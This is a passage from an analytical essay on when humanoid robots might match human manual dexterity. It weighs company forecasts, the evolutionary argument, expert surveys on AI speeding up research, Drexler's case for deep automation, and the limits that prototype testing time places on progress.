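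Musk and his competitors have a financial interest in optimistic forecasts. Figure has raised almost $2 billion since 2022, which would have been difficult if it had told investors to wait twenty years. The forecasts could still be right, and the companies can point to rapid progress. The winning time for 100 metres at the Beijing robot games more than halved in a year, and human activity data greatly raised the success rate of Figure's robots in unfamiliar homes. Only the second result is relevant to work done with the hands, and it comes from a single comparison. Fortune (2026), reporting on the half-marathon, noted that widespread commercial use of humanoids would still take time.

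The five-year forecast will be wrong if most humanoid robots working in 2030 still repeat one or two rehearsed tasks or depend on remote operators.

### What evolution adds to a forecast

The evolutionary argument implies an order in which machines will match human abilities, but not when they will do so. Moravec accepted the argument and still expected a fairly short lag, while Erdil's ranking of jobs leaves the length of the wait open. Robots that could do a plumber's work before AI could manage a company would be strong evidence against Erdil's version, but a long wait for both would not be.

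### Would AI research shorten the lag?

All these dates could be too late if AI takes over much of the engineering. An AI system can write simulators, compare thousands of training methods and search the records of failed attempts for a common cause.

Researchers take seriously the idea that AI could greatly speed up technological progress. The surveys included an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports a median 80 per cent chance of a dramatic speed-up within thirty years of machines outperforming people at every task. The second figure doesn't help predict when robots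 will match human physical ability, because machines that outperform people at every task would already have caught up with the human hand.

The engineer Eric Drexler applies the idea to manufacturing in AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*. He imagines a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots, each making whole products, or a line of 1,000 simple devices that each perform one motion. If a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line produces 1,000 times as much for the same money. Such lines are expensive to design, but Drexler expects AI to remove much of that expense.

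This could make robot hands far cheaper. He quotes a BBC report in which a Chinese company says that using AI for engineering work cut the cost of its chess-playing robot from around $40,000 to $1,000. The figures are the company's own, and chess pieces are easy to pick up. Drexler's argument also implies that factories have less need for dexterous robots, because engineers can design the surroundings to suit simple machines, but nobody can redesign every kitchen that way.

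The main reply is that faster thinking doesn't shorten the time hardware takes to wear out in tests. Suppose a new robot hand takes 24 months to develop, half of it spent on design and software and half on building prototypes and testing them until they break. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast, the project still takes just over 13 months, and even instant design and software would only reduce that to 12.

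AI could shorten the second half somewhat. A laboratory can wear out 100 different robot hands in the time it takes to wear out one, and better predictions would mean fewer rounds of prototypes. But somebody has to build the 100 hands, and a factory that makes millions of hands needs suppliers, machine tools and trained staff.

How much AI research helps therefore depends on what limits robots. For tasks that people can already do through a robot by remote control, better software might close most of the gap quickly. Robots could not do tasks that need a better hand until someone built one. If AI did most of the engineering at robot companies for two or three years and success rates in unfamiliar homes rose no faster than before, the case for a large speed-up would look weak. The reply would be hard to defend if hands became cheaper and more durable as quickly as their control policies improved.
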